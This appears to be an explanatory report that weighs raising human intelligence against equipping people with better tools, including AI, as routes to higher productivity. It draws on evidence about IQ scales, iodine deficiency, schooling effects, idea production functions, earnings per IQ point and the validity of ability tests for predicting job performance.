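# Raising human intelligence or building better AI as routes to higher productivity

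## What counts as raising intelligence, and what counts as productivity?

Productivity is the amount of goods and services people produce from a given amount of work and equipment, and its growth is the main reason living standards rise over the long run. Societies can try to raise it by making people more able, either by protecting growing brains from malnutrition and poisons or by improving the minds of people who are already healthy. They can also give people better tools for thinking, such as writing, spreadsheets and now artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that does tasks that used to need human thought.

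A government or donor with a fixed budget has to choose between these routes or combine them. It could pay to add iodine to a country's salt, which prevents the mental impairment that iodine deficiency causes. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) puts the cost at about five US cents per person a year. Or it could spend the money on computers, training or AI software for the same people. To compare how much output each purchase yields, it needs a measure of ability and a measure of output, and the usual measure of each is easy to misread.

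### The IQ scale

An IQ test is a set of mental tasks, such as defining words, completing patterns and repeating strings of digits backwards. Testers convert the raw result into a score that shows how a person did relative to others of the same age. By convention, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 15. Scores follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

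Someone with an IQ of 100 outscores half the population. A gain of 4 points, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, would move that person to about the 61st percentile, and a gain of 15 points would move them to the 84th. The same 4 points would raise a person's rank much less near the top. Someone at 130 already outscores about 98 people in a hundred and would pass only one more.

Percentiles stop being useful when everybody gains, which is the aim of a national nutrition programme. If everyone in a population gains 4 IQ points, their percentile ranks within it stay the same, and the average returns to 100 when the publishers next re-standardise the test. The gain is visible only against the old norms. By those norms, and assuming the bell curve keeps its shape, the share of people above 130 would rise from about 2.3% to just over 4%, while the share below 70 would fall by about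 half.

IQ points also do not measure an amount of intelligence in the way that grams measure weight. The psychologist Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not equivalent to a rise from 133 to 136. That claim makes IQ closer to a ranking than to the "interval" scale Haier calls it, since equal steps on an interval scale are equal by definition. Either way, nobody can convert a 4-point gain into a percentage gain in ability. Estimating the economic value of a point therefore requires evidence from outside the test about what people with different scores produce.

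### Test scores and general ability

Psychologists take IQ seriously because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all other kinds. Charles Spearman found this pattern in 1904, and later researchers have kept finding it. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe a reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century data sets, all of which showed it. In each, a single common component, called general cognitive ability or *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance, sometimes more. *g* hardly depends on which tests the researcher picks, because the *g* from one varied set of tests correlates highly with the *g* from another. Researchers still don't know what produces it.

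The remaining 60% or so matters for anyone who wants to raise scores. A person may do well on a vocabulary test because of high general ability, a gift for verbal tasks, practice with that type of question, or, as Deary and colleagues put it, just having a good day. An intervention can work on any of these. Haier gives the example of a student who takes a college entrance exam while ill and again when well. The second score is higher, but the student has not become more intelligent. People also improve simply by taking a test twice. And if researchers recruit people because they scored badly, the group's average will tend to rise on the next test even without treatment, because some of the low scores were bad luck, an effect called regression to the mean.

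Even a lasting gain may be limited to particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had sat an intelligence test at age 11, and all were invited to take ten different tests at about 70. The researchers compared three accounts of how extra schooling might have raised the later scores: by improving general intelligence (*g*) and, through it, all the scores; by improving both *g* and a few particular skills; or by improving particular skills only. The last account fitted best. Schooling was most strongly linked to remembering a story and had no detectable direct link to three tests of holding items briefly in mind.

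The rise in scores across generations, known as the Flynn effect, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) found gains of about three IQ points per decade among 1,187 children tested in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1957 and 1999. But on eight of eleven subtests, the gain was larger or smaller than expected from how closely the subtest tracks *g*. Scores on tasks with blocks and pictures rose more than expected, and scores on verbal tasks rose less.

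Some psychologists call such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that the harm from iodine deficiency or a head injury also fails to line up neatly with *g*, yet nobody dismisses it. Researchers also disagree about what *g* is, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes two possibilities. If *g* is a single underlying cause, the schooling evidence suggests that education does not change it. If *g* is only the pattern that appears when separate skills help one another grow, it is unsurprising that education would act on those skills one by one.

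As far as output is concerned, the reply to the "hollow" charge seems right, because employers pay for skills and a broad rise in useful skills is worth having whatever its statistical structure. But estimates of what an IQ point is worth come mostly from comparing people who differ in *g* and in much else. Multiplying such an estimate by a gain in two or three trained skills assumes that the trained person now resembles someone who had scored higher all along, which may be false.

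### How a study can show that a treatment worked

A randomised trial deals with practice, luck and regression to the mean. Researchers randomly assign some villages, say, to receive iodised salt and others to receive ordinary salt. With enough villages, the two groups will be alike on average in income, schooling and everything that nobody recorded. Both groups sit the test equally often, so practice lifts both, and any gap in scores beyond what luck would produce is the effect of the iodine. But researchers who treat pregnant women must wait more than twenty years to measure any effect on their children's wages.

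For long-run outcomes, economists therefore often use natural experiments, in which an event outside people's control assigns them to groups in place of a coin toss. Ritchie and colleagues describe one from Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, in an order that was close to random. Men took an intelligence test at 19 when they entered military service, which gave researchers more than 100,000 scores. One method they used was difference-in-differences. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that average scores rose from 98 to 102 in areas that had just adopted the reform and from 99 to 100 in areas that had not. The estimated effect of the reform is the 4-point rise minus the 1-point rise, or 3 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that was raising scores everywhere,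 including the Flynn effect. The result holds only if scores in both sets of areas would have changed by the same amount without the reform. No one can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether scores moved in parallel before the reform. The Norwegian estimate was 3.7 IQ points per extra year of school.

That figure is compatible with the finding from the 1936 cohort. The Norwegian design provides much stronger evidence that schooling caused a gain, since the Scottish analysis relies on adjusting for childhood scores, but the Scottish data are more informative about the kind of gain.

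### Repairing, enhancing and equipping

Deficiency correction prevents poor nutrition or toxins from reducing people's ability, for example by iodising salt or removing lead from paint. Cognitive enhancement raises the ability of people who are already healthy and well nourished, for instance with a drug that improves memory. An external tool changes what a person can do without changing their brain.

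Some writers draw these lines elsewhere. Bostrom and Roache define cognitive enhancement as improving the mind's core capacities through "internal or external information processing systems", which includes the World Wide Web and even peer-reviewed journals. They also present iodine as their leading example of enhancement policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* entry reports a narrower standard usage, under which the word covers biomedical interventions that go "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". The wide definition is useful because it stops people from fixating on pills when a cheaper route to the same end exists. But it would put iodized salt, stimulants and software under one name, and this report needs to compare them. So "enhancement" here excludes deficiency correction and external tools, but includes non-medical methods such as mental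 training, and schooling where it raises the ability of healthy children.

Whether an intervention counts as correction or enhancement depends more on the recipient than on the intervention itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ankle surgery, which is treatment for an injured patient and enhancement for a cyclist seeking an edge. Similarly, an iodine supplement corrects a deficiency in one woman but would count as attempted enhancement in another who already gets enough. Correction can at most restore what was lost, so a large effect in a deficient region is no evidence that the same supplement would have any effect in a well-fed one.

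Bostrom and Roache also give a reason why a small gain in ability might compete with a large gain from a tool. They wrote that drugs typically improved performance on a laboratory task by 10–20%, while memory tricks could improve it by 1,000% or more, but only on that task. A modest improvement in working memory would help with every job that uses it. The argument was fair in 2009, when most software did one thing, but it is weaker against AI systems that write, program and analyse data. Whether tools or intelligence now limit growth more is a separate dispute.

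### Output per hour, and what lies behind it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is what remains of output growth after statisticians have also accounted for capital, meaning equipment, buildings, software and the like. In its simplest form:

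growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

For example, a workshop's staff might work 20,000 hours a year and add $1,000,000 of value to the materials they buy, so labour productivity is $50 an hour. If they work the same hours the next year with 6% more equipment and, at unchanged prices, add $1,050,000, labour productivity rises by 5%, to $52.50. If a third of the workshop's income goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds to labour, the extra equipment explains a third of 6%, or 2 percentage points, of that rise. The other 3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

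Suppose all of that 3% came from sharper staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not attribute the gain to that, because it adjusts labour input for age, sex, education and self-employment but has no measure of ability. If the workers were sharper because they had stayed longer at school, the adjustment might count labour input as 1.5% higher, and 1 point of the 3 would move to "labour composition". If they were sharper because their mothers had enough iodine, and their schooling was the same, all 3 points would stay in total factor productivity, alongside better management and new technology. Gains from tools are split up too, because software that a firm buys counts as capital.

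Labour productivity is therefore the fairer measure for comparing the two routes, because it captures a gain from either. But it ignores the cost of the extra equipment, so the cost of each route has to be considered separately. It also misses the gain when people find work because they are more able, which raises total output but not necessarily output per hour.

OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) puts labour productivity growth in 2024 at 1.2% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at 2.2% in the United States. A programme that gave an average OECD economy a one-time, permanent 1% rise in productivity would be worth about ten months of growth at the OECD's 2024 rate. A programme that added a percentage point to growth every year would have a far larger effect. Writers on human ability and on AI sometimes confuse the two.

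### Why higher earnings are only a proxy

Most studies of nutrition or intelligence measure test scores, and the better ones measure wages. Hardly any measure national output. To infer output from wages, researchers must assume, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does in its accounts, that markets are perfectly competitive, so employers pay each worker the value of what that worker adds. Under that assumption, a worker who earns 5% more produces 5% more.

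The assumption can fail because some of the reward for ability comes from outranking other people. If a fixed number of well-paid government posts go to the highest scorers in an entrance exam, a cleverer candidate gains a salary that another candidate loses, and the country produces little more than before. Schundeln and Playforth (2008) provide some evidence of this from India in *Private versus Social Returns to Human Capital*. They found that rising education between 1961 and 2001 was associated with faster growth in states with small governments, but had no statistically significant effect in states where the government employed a large share of workers. They interpret this as large governments absorbing educated people. The evidence is about schooling rather than IQ, but the same reasoning applies to IQ.

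The effect of raising ability also depends on how many people's ability rises. A study that compares a few treated people with their untreated neighbours measures what ability earns while it is scarce. When a whole generation improves, able workers become plentiful and the premium on their skills should shrink. Khanna (2023), in *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, put the return to a year of schooling in India at 13.4% of earnings and estimated that this kind of adjustment had lowered returns by 6.6 percentage points. That estimate is unreliable, because Roodman (2023), in a comment with the same title, found that four districts close to the study's cut-off were missing from the data. Restoring them shrank the effect on wages by 63%, and with more suitable statistical methods the effects on both schooling and wages became indistinguishable from zero. The economic reasoning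 doesn't depend on Khanna's estimate, but the effect on output is smaller than the effect on skilled wages, because part of the premium that skilled workers lose goes to other people, such as the unskilled workers who have become scarcer.

Wages can also understate the gain, because comparisons of individual pay miss spillovers, the benefits that one person's ability brings to others. For example, a good engineer may save colleagues from a mistake, or an inventor's idea may spread to firms that never paid for it. Much of the economic case for enhancement rests on these spillovers. National accounts miss some gains too. Public services such as state schools mostly have no market price, so statisticians usually estimate their output from what goes into them, as OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries* explains. If a country's teachers and public-hospital nurses all became better at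 their jobs on the same pay, its accounts would show almost no rise in productivity in those services.

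## Why might smarter people make an economy and its science more productive?

The best-known arguments for raising intelligence rely on spillovers, particularly in science, where one person's discovery can help everyone.

In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for the podcast of the journal *Nature*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) argued that no advance would apply more widely than a better-performing brain. Some advances speed up others, but in different numbers of fields. Relativity helps cosmologists but is of little use to geneticists, whereas statistics, computers and peer review help researchers in almost every field. He reasoned that a modest improvement that reaches every field can therefore be worth more than a profound one in a single field.

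Bostrom then imagined a cheap, completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by just 1%. A single user would hardly notice. But he put the number of scientists in the world at 10 million, and concluded that if all of them took the drug, science would speed up by "roughly the same amount" as if 100,000 more scientists had joined. Each year the drug's inventor would contribute 100,000 times as much as the average scientist, more than Einstein or Darwin did at their peak. In a later repost, 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science*, the quoted phrase became "at least the same amount", with a note that the true effect was probably much greater. The repost gives no reason for the change.

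In the Uehiro Centre's *The perfect cognition enhancer*, Anders Sandberg estimated how much ending iodine deficiency would raise incomes. He cited an estimate that iodine-deficient populations score 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points below others and assumed that each point is worth about 1% of income, so ending the deficiency should raise their average income by at least 10%. He thought this was conservative, because able people make one another more productive and because iodine deficiency also causes apathy and illness. He added that if an enhancer could improve healthy people's cognition by as much, the case for making it widely available would be equally strong.

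Both of Sandberg's inputs need checking against evidence on wages and iodine. Even if they are right, an IQ gain from correcting a deficiency does not show that anyone can raise IQ in healthy people, or that IQ points above 100 are worth as much as those below it.

In *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (2011), Sandberg and Julian Savulescu list three ways enhancement could help an economy, which are smaller losses, benefits to the individual and benefits to society as a whole. Bostrom and Roache offer some evidence for each. People with higher test scores have fewer accidents, do better in education and cooperate more often in laboratory games where players can gain by cheating each other. These findings compare people who already differ, so they don't prove that raising someone's score would make them more careful or cooperative.

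### What would a 1% improvement be?

Bostrom's arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear what the 1% refers to. It can't be 1% of a person's IQ, because the IQ scale has no true zero. It could be 1% more words recalled from a list, or reactions that are 1% faster, but neither shows how much more research a scientist would do. Bostrom and Roache say it is unclear how much gains in laboratory tests carry over to real tasks.

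The calculation works if "1% better" means that each scientist produces 1% more useful research. That definition is reasonable, but it assumes what a trial of the drug would need to establish. At Sandberg's rate of 1% of income per IQ point, Bostrom's drug is worth roughly one IQ point, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The rate for scientists could be quite different.

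The comparison with 100,000 new scientists also assumes that the recruits would be as good as the people already doing research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as the research workforce has grown, because of who chooses to go into research. If so, 100,000 recruits would add less than 1% to the world's research effort, and the drug would be the better choice. But recruits can run additional experiments, while a slightly sharper chemist may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

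### From more research to more knowledge

Suppose the drug does raise research effort by 1%. How much more knowledge does the world end up with? Economists approach this with an "idea production function", an equation that links research effort to new ideas. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, discusses a standard version, which can be written as:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer A from total factor productivity.
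- dA/dt is the amount of new knowledge added each year.
- R is effective research effort, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by how productive each one is. Bostrom's drug raises R by 1%.
- c is a constant that sets the units.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the yearly output of new knowledge. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises output by only about 41%, because some researchers are chasing the same results.
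- φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, people have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work.

When scientists start taking the drug, R rises by 1% and the yearly output of new knowledge rises by about λ percent. If λ is 1, that is exactly Bostrom's claim. To see what happens later, divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of knowledge:

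growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, a larger A makes this growth rate smaller, so the extra knowledge the drug produces slows further growth. Assuming that R otherwise keeps rising as before, growth eventually falls back to its old rate, and R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ) returns to its old value. Since R^λ is about λ percent higher than it would have been, A^(1−φ) must be too, which makes A permanently higher by about λ/(1−φ) percent.

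*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures US research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, that effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth gradually declined. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Assuming λ is 1, the paper estimates 1−φ at 3.4, which makes φ about −2.4.

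With those values, a lasting 1% rise in research effort raises the long-run level of productivity by 1% ÷ 3.4, or about 0.29%. By Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment, about half of that gain arrives in the first 14 years if productivity normally grows at 1.5% a year.

A gain of 0.29% equals two to three months of ordinary progress. This is far less than one might expect from "1% faster science", but in a world economy producing, say, $100 trillion a year, it would still be worth $290 billion every year. Bostrom's comparison with extra scientists also holds, because they would face the same diminishing returns.

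The gain from extra research effort varies widely between fields. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1−φ at 0.2, so 1% more effort would eventually make chips about 5% denser than they would otherwise be. For corn yields, their two estimates are 7.2 and 4.5, which imply that the same increase in effort would eventually raise yields by 0.14% to 0.22%.

Other economists dispute the estimates, and most of their objections would make the gain larger. Ekerdt and Wu think that a substantial part of the fall in research productivity reflects a decline in researchers' average ability. If so, effective research effort grew more slowly than Bloom and colleagues assumed, and each unit of it achieved more. Alston and Pardey's *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022) uses detailed evidence from US agriculture to challenge the claim that research productivity is falling at all.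 Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. The survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes pooled studies that show fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which would lower λ and shrink the gain, but only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which would bring φ closer to 1 and enlarge the gain.

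The dispute matters less in the short run. If the critics are completely right and φ is 1, the drug would speed up growth forever, raising productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 1.515%. After 20 years, productivity would be 0.3% higher than without the drug, compared with 0.19% on the estimate from Bloom and colleagues. The gap would become large only after a century, when the gains would be about 1.5% and 0.29%.

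When φ is below 1, growth would stay permanently higher only if ability kept rising. Jones doubts that education can make this happen. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone gets 20 years of it, researchers are better than they would be without schooling, but they don't keep improving from one generation to the next. A single intelligence-enhancing drug would likewise give only a one-time gain. Still, a series of one-time gains can support growth for a long time. Jones estimates that more than 80% of US growth since 1950 came from changes that can't continue indefinitely, such as rising education and a growing share of people doing research.

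### Do the ablest people make most of the discoveries?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that every scientist contributes equally. If a few exceptionally able people make most of the important discoveries, a small rise in ability across a whole population could have a disproportionate effect, because a small shift in a bell curve causes the largest proportional changes at its extremes. If everyone gained one IQ point, the share of people above 100 on the old norms would rise by about a twentieth, the share above 130 by about a sixth, and the share above 145 by about a quarter.

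Whether this matters depends on how closely discovery is related to ability. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) studied about 350,000 Finnish men born between 1961 and 1984. Most Finnish men take an IQ test when they start military service, usually at around 20. The study matched the men's scores on the test's visual puzzles to European patent records and found 4,754 inventors among them.

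The chance of becoming an inventor rose with IQ, and it rose fastest near the top. Men at the very top of the range were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. With parents' income, occupation and education held constant, men in the top 5% for IQ were still 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than men slightly below the middle. That is a large difference, because only about 1.3% of the whole sample were inventors. The difference was still 3.2 points when brothers born no more than three years apart were compared, which removes whatever the brothers shared at home. It did not hold up among twins, but very few of the inventors had a twin brother.

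These figures support the idea that gains could be more than proportional. The middle and the very top of the range are roughly 30 to 40 IQ points apart, so a five- to sixfold difference means about 4–6% more inventors per point. If raising everyone by one point increased effective research effort by 5%, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues would imply a long-run productivity gain of about 1.5%, five times the gain from Bostrom's drug.

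That is probably too generous. Brothers with different scores may also differ in curiosity or ambition, which a higher score alone would not supply. High ability is also far from sufficient, since about 19 in 20 of the men in the top 5% for IQ never patented anything, and only 19% of the inventors came from that group. Patent counts give the same weight to a minor improvement as to a major breakthrough, although Aghion and colleagues report that their results hold for highly cited inventions alone.

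Mathematics gives a better view of exceptional work. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this contest, school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. The researchers looked up the contestants' later doctorates, publications, citations and prizes, and compared contestants from the same country and year.

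The average contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 16 out of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. The differences were largest for the highest achievements. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the world's top ten mathematics departments. Only about 0.2% of contestants ever won the medal, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

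Differences in ability therefore seem to matter even among people who are exceptionally good at mathematics. But an Olympiad score also reflects training and enthusiasm, and Agarwal and Gaule note that their measure of talent could be a product of practice. So a drug that improved memory might not turn a silver medallist into the kind of person who wins gold.

An able newcomer may also succeed partly by taking a place someone else would have had, as when government posts go to the highest scorers in an exam. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that talented Russian mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed displaced some American mathematicians. In such cases, science gains only the difference between what the newcomers produce and what the people they replaced would have produced.

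The Olympiad study also shows how much existing ability goes unused in research. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had produced research at the rich-country rate, the whole group's publications would have been 10% higher and its citations 17% higher. Some of these contestants may have done valuable work outside mathematics. Even so, for this small group, better opportunities might have added more research than Bostrom's drug would have.

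### Could anyone make such a drug, and would people take it?

Bostrom assumes in his example that somebody has already done the hardest part, inventing a safe drug that improves all-round performance. Sandberg concedes that such an enhancer may be hard to find, because it is easier to fix a deficiency than to improve on something that evolution has shaped. Improving one ability can also damage another. Bostrom and Roache point out that stimulants keep people awake but prevent the strengthening of memories that happens during sleep. A drug could therefore improve performance on the tasks in a trial while making people slightly worse at tasks that nobody tested.

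They blame regulation as well as biology. Regulators approve drugs that treat or prevent diseases, so companies have little reason to develop one that only helps healthy people. Academics struggle to get funding for the same reason. Changing the rules might bring more candidate drugs to trial, but it would not make those drugs effective.

A successful drug would also need to be widely used. If only a tenth of scientists took it, research effort would rise by 0.1% and long-run productivity by about 0.03%. Bostrom's description suggests that uptake might be low, because each user would hardly notice the benefit, most of which would go to other people, but would bear the whole cost and any risk of side effects. A mild stimulant can become extremely popular, as caffeine has, but people can feel caffeine working.

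Iodine avoids most of these problems. It already exists, it is cheap, and it reaches people through salt they would buy anyway, so they don't each have to decide whether a small gain is worth the trouble. Yet in 2009, Bostrom and Roache put the number of people with iodine deficiency at two billion.

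## How much more does a person, or a country, produce per IQ point?

Sandberg's estimate for iodine assumed that each IQ point adds about 1% to income. Published figures for individuals run from 0.9% to 3.6%, so a gain of 4 points could raise a person's pay by about 4% to 14%. The researchers disagree less than this range suggests, because they measured somewhat different things.

### What an extra point earns

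Many of the estimates come from economists pricing the harm that lead does to children's brains. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* collects them. In the 1980s, analysts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency cautiously assumed that one IQ point adds 0.9–1.0% to earnings. Schwartz raised the figure to 1.76% in 1994. A year later Salkever put it at 2.09% for men and 3.63% for women, or 2.37% combined. In a 2008 version of *Smart Policy*, Bostrom cites Salkever's results, rounded to 2.1% and 3.6%, as those of "one typical study", but they are the highest of these estimates.

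Schooling explains much of the spread in these estimates. Able children tend to stay at school longer, and people with more schooling earn more. Salkever's figures include this effect of schooling, which accounts for 41% of the total for men and 61% for women. Without it, the figures fall to about 1.2% per IQ point for men and 1.4% for women. Schwartz's 1.76% falls further, to about 0.5%.

The right version depends on who gains the points. If better nutrition makes children sharper and they stay at school longer as a result, their higher pay is an effect of the nutrition, although somebody has to pay for the extra schooling. A 40-year-old who takes a memory drug has already left school, so they would get only the direct effect of higher intelligence on pay.

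Family background can inflate the estimates. Children from well-off homes tend to score higher, and their parents may also help them with money and contacts. Unless researchers adjust for this, they attribute the effect of that help to IQ. A more recent US estimate, which adjusts for family background and behaviour, is 1.4% higher earnings per point. Over an American's lifetime that comes to $10,600–13,100 in today's money, if future earnings count for 3% less with each year of delay.

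Errors in the tests, by contrast, make the estimated return too low. Suppose a tenth of the variation in scores is luck on the day. Two people whose scores differ by 10 points then differ by only 9 points on average in whatever the test measures, and a true return of 1.5% per point shows up as 1.35%. Adjusting for schooling and family background lowers the estimate further, because it removes real differences between people but leaves the luck.

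Annual earnings also depend on hours worked. Someone who works 2% more hours at the same wage earns 2% more in a year but is no more productive per hour. Lin, Lutter and Ruhm (2018), in *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes*, found that cognitive skill raises earnings by a larger percentage for American women than for men, and that hours explain more of this difference than hourly wages do. A good part of Salkever's 3.6% for women therefore probably comes from working more hours.

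Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, found that among Americans born late in the baby boom, each IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year after adjusting for various other factors. For someone earning $40,000, that is 0.6% to 1.5%, which is closer to the cautious estimates than to Salkever's.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, but the people with the most to gain from better nutrition live in poor countries. For India, Lutter, Colson and Cooke resorted to combining experts' best guesses. A subsistence farmer may have fewer ways to turn ability into income than an American office worker, so the American percentages may not apply in poor countries.

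### Do people with higher scores do better work?

Occupational psychologists link ability with output more directly, by correlating test scores with job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. They call this correlation the test's "validity". A validity of 0 means that scores don't help predict who will do the job well, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. With a validity of 0.3, workers who score one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher perform 0.3 standard deviations better on average.

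For more than twenty years, the usual estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut it to 0.31 in 2022 and explained why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Their argument is about "range restriction". Employers tend to hire the applicants who seem most able, so a firm's staff differ less in ability than its applicants did. This makes a test look less useful than it is, just as height seems unimportant among professional basketball players, so psychologists adjust the correlation upwards.

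To calculate the adjustment, researchers need the spread of scores among both applicants and staff. Only studies that tested people before hiring have both. Earlier researchers applied the adjustment from those studies to all the rest, although about 80% of studies tested existing employees. Employers had usually chosen those employees by means other than the test, which would narrow the range of scores only slightly. Sackett and colleagues concluded that the usual adjustment was far too large.

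*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts validity lower still, at 0.22 in studies from this century. One possible reason is that there are fewer factory jobs and more teamwork, so supervisors now judge people partly on how they treat their colleagues.

Other psychologists think the cut went too far. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that 88% of the studies behind the 0.31 figure used a single American test battery, whose manual reports the spread of scores in every group. The spread within a group averaged about two-thirds of that in the whole workforce. By the standard formula, a validity of 0.31 in such a narrow group implies about 0.44 in the full workforce. Sackett and co-authors answer similar criticism in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. They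 favour adjusting for a narrow spread whenever the necessary information exists, but say that studies often don't record how employers chose their staff.

Sackett and colleagues studied how well a test helps an employer choose between applicants. The value of ability across a whole population should be estimated from the full workforce, which favours the higher figure.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, object to the ratings because supervisors see only part of what their staff do and have their own biases. In older studies they reanalysed, validity was 0.27 when supervisors rated performance and 0.49 when observers watched people carry out set tasks. Sackett and colleagues note that a soldier who repairs a radio in front of an examiner is trying hard, whereas output over a year also depends on effort when nobody is watching.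 Neither ratings nor set tasks measure output itself, and the validity for output probably lies between the two figures.

A rough calculation turns these correlations into percentages:

gain in output per IQ point = validity × spread of output between workers ÷ 15

If the standard deviation of output among people in the same job is 30% of the average, one IQ point adds about 0.4% to output with a validity of 0.22, 0.6% with 0.31 and 1% with 0.51. The 30% is an assumption, and the real figure varies from job to job. These gains leave out any benefit from moving to a more demanding job, so it makes sense that they are smaller than most estimates based on earnings.

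### Does extra ability stop paying near the top?

Correcting deficiencies mostly helps people who would otherwise score low, whereas a drug for healthy people would add points in the middle and at the top. If pay stopped rising with ability above some level, enhancing healthy people would be worth less than the average gain per IQ point implies.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on cognitive tests taken as military conscripts. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

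In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) looked for the same pattern in Finland and did not find it. The main analysis covered men born between 1962 and 1974 and used their average earnings from age 35 to 45. Narrowing it to the 336,000 men with a test score and complete earnings records made little difference. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, compared with about the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Average scores rose more steeply towards the top of the earnings distribution. Terviö could not explain why two similar countries with similar tests differed.

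The Swedish result shows the average ability of the highest earners, which is different from how much earnings rise with ability. A rich heir to a family firm who has ordinary ability lowers that average without changing how ability affects anyone else's earnings. Measuring that effect requires grouping people by test score and then comparing their earnings. When Terviö did this, men's earnings rank rose almost linearly from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster above that. These comparisons don't adjust for family background, but they give no sign that IQ points above 100 are worth less than points below it.

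### When everyone gains a point

All of these estimates compare people within one economy. A national programme would raise everyone's IQ, so the country's gain could be smaller or larger than they suggest.

A country's gain per IQ point would be smaller than 1.4% if part of the reward for ability comes from outranking other people, because that part disappears when everyone gains. The country gains 0.9% per point if a third of the 1.4% comes from outranking others, and 0.7% if half does.

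Nobody has a good estimate of the positional share. The objection is strongest near the top, because a country has only so many chief executives and senior judges, and the steep rise in Finnish earnings there may partly be a reward for rank rather than output. Supervisors' ratings don't settle the matter, because a manager who grades staff against one another would give the same grades if they all improved. The tests that Cucina and Hayes prefer are more informative, because whether a soldier gets a radio working doesn't depend on how well other soldiers do. People with higher ability did better at such tasks, so at least part of the return must be real output.

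The gain is larger if intelligent people also make those around them more productive. The economist Garett Jones (not the Jones of the growth equations) argues that they do, for several reasons.

One benefit of higher intelligence is cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same pair play repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, which punishes cheating. In a 2019 experiment by Proto and colleagues, students took an IQ test and later played a repeated game of this kind with partners who had similar scores, without knowing how the researchers had matched them. Pairs with above-average scores were much more likely to end up cooperating all the time. Three other experiments also found a positive relationship, and three of the four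 results were statistically significant. The benefit depends on both players, because clever people are not especially kind but seem better at seeing that cooperation is in their interest.

Patience could have a similar effect. People with higher scores more often choose a larger reward later over a smaller one now, so they might save more, and because savings tend to stay in the country, other people there would find it easier to borrow. However, Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007) reports that Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth, which suggests that high scorers saved a smaller share of their higher incomes than others did.

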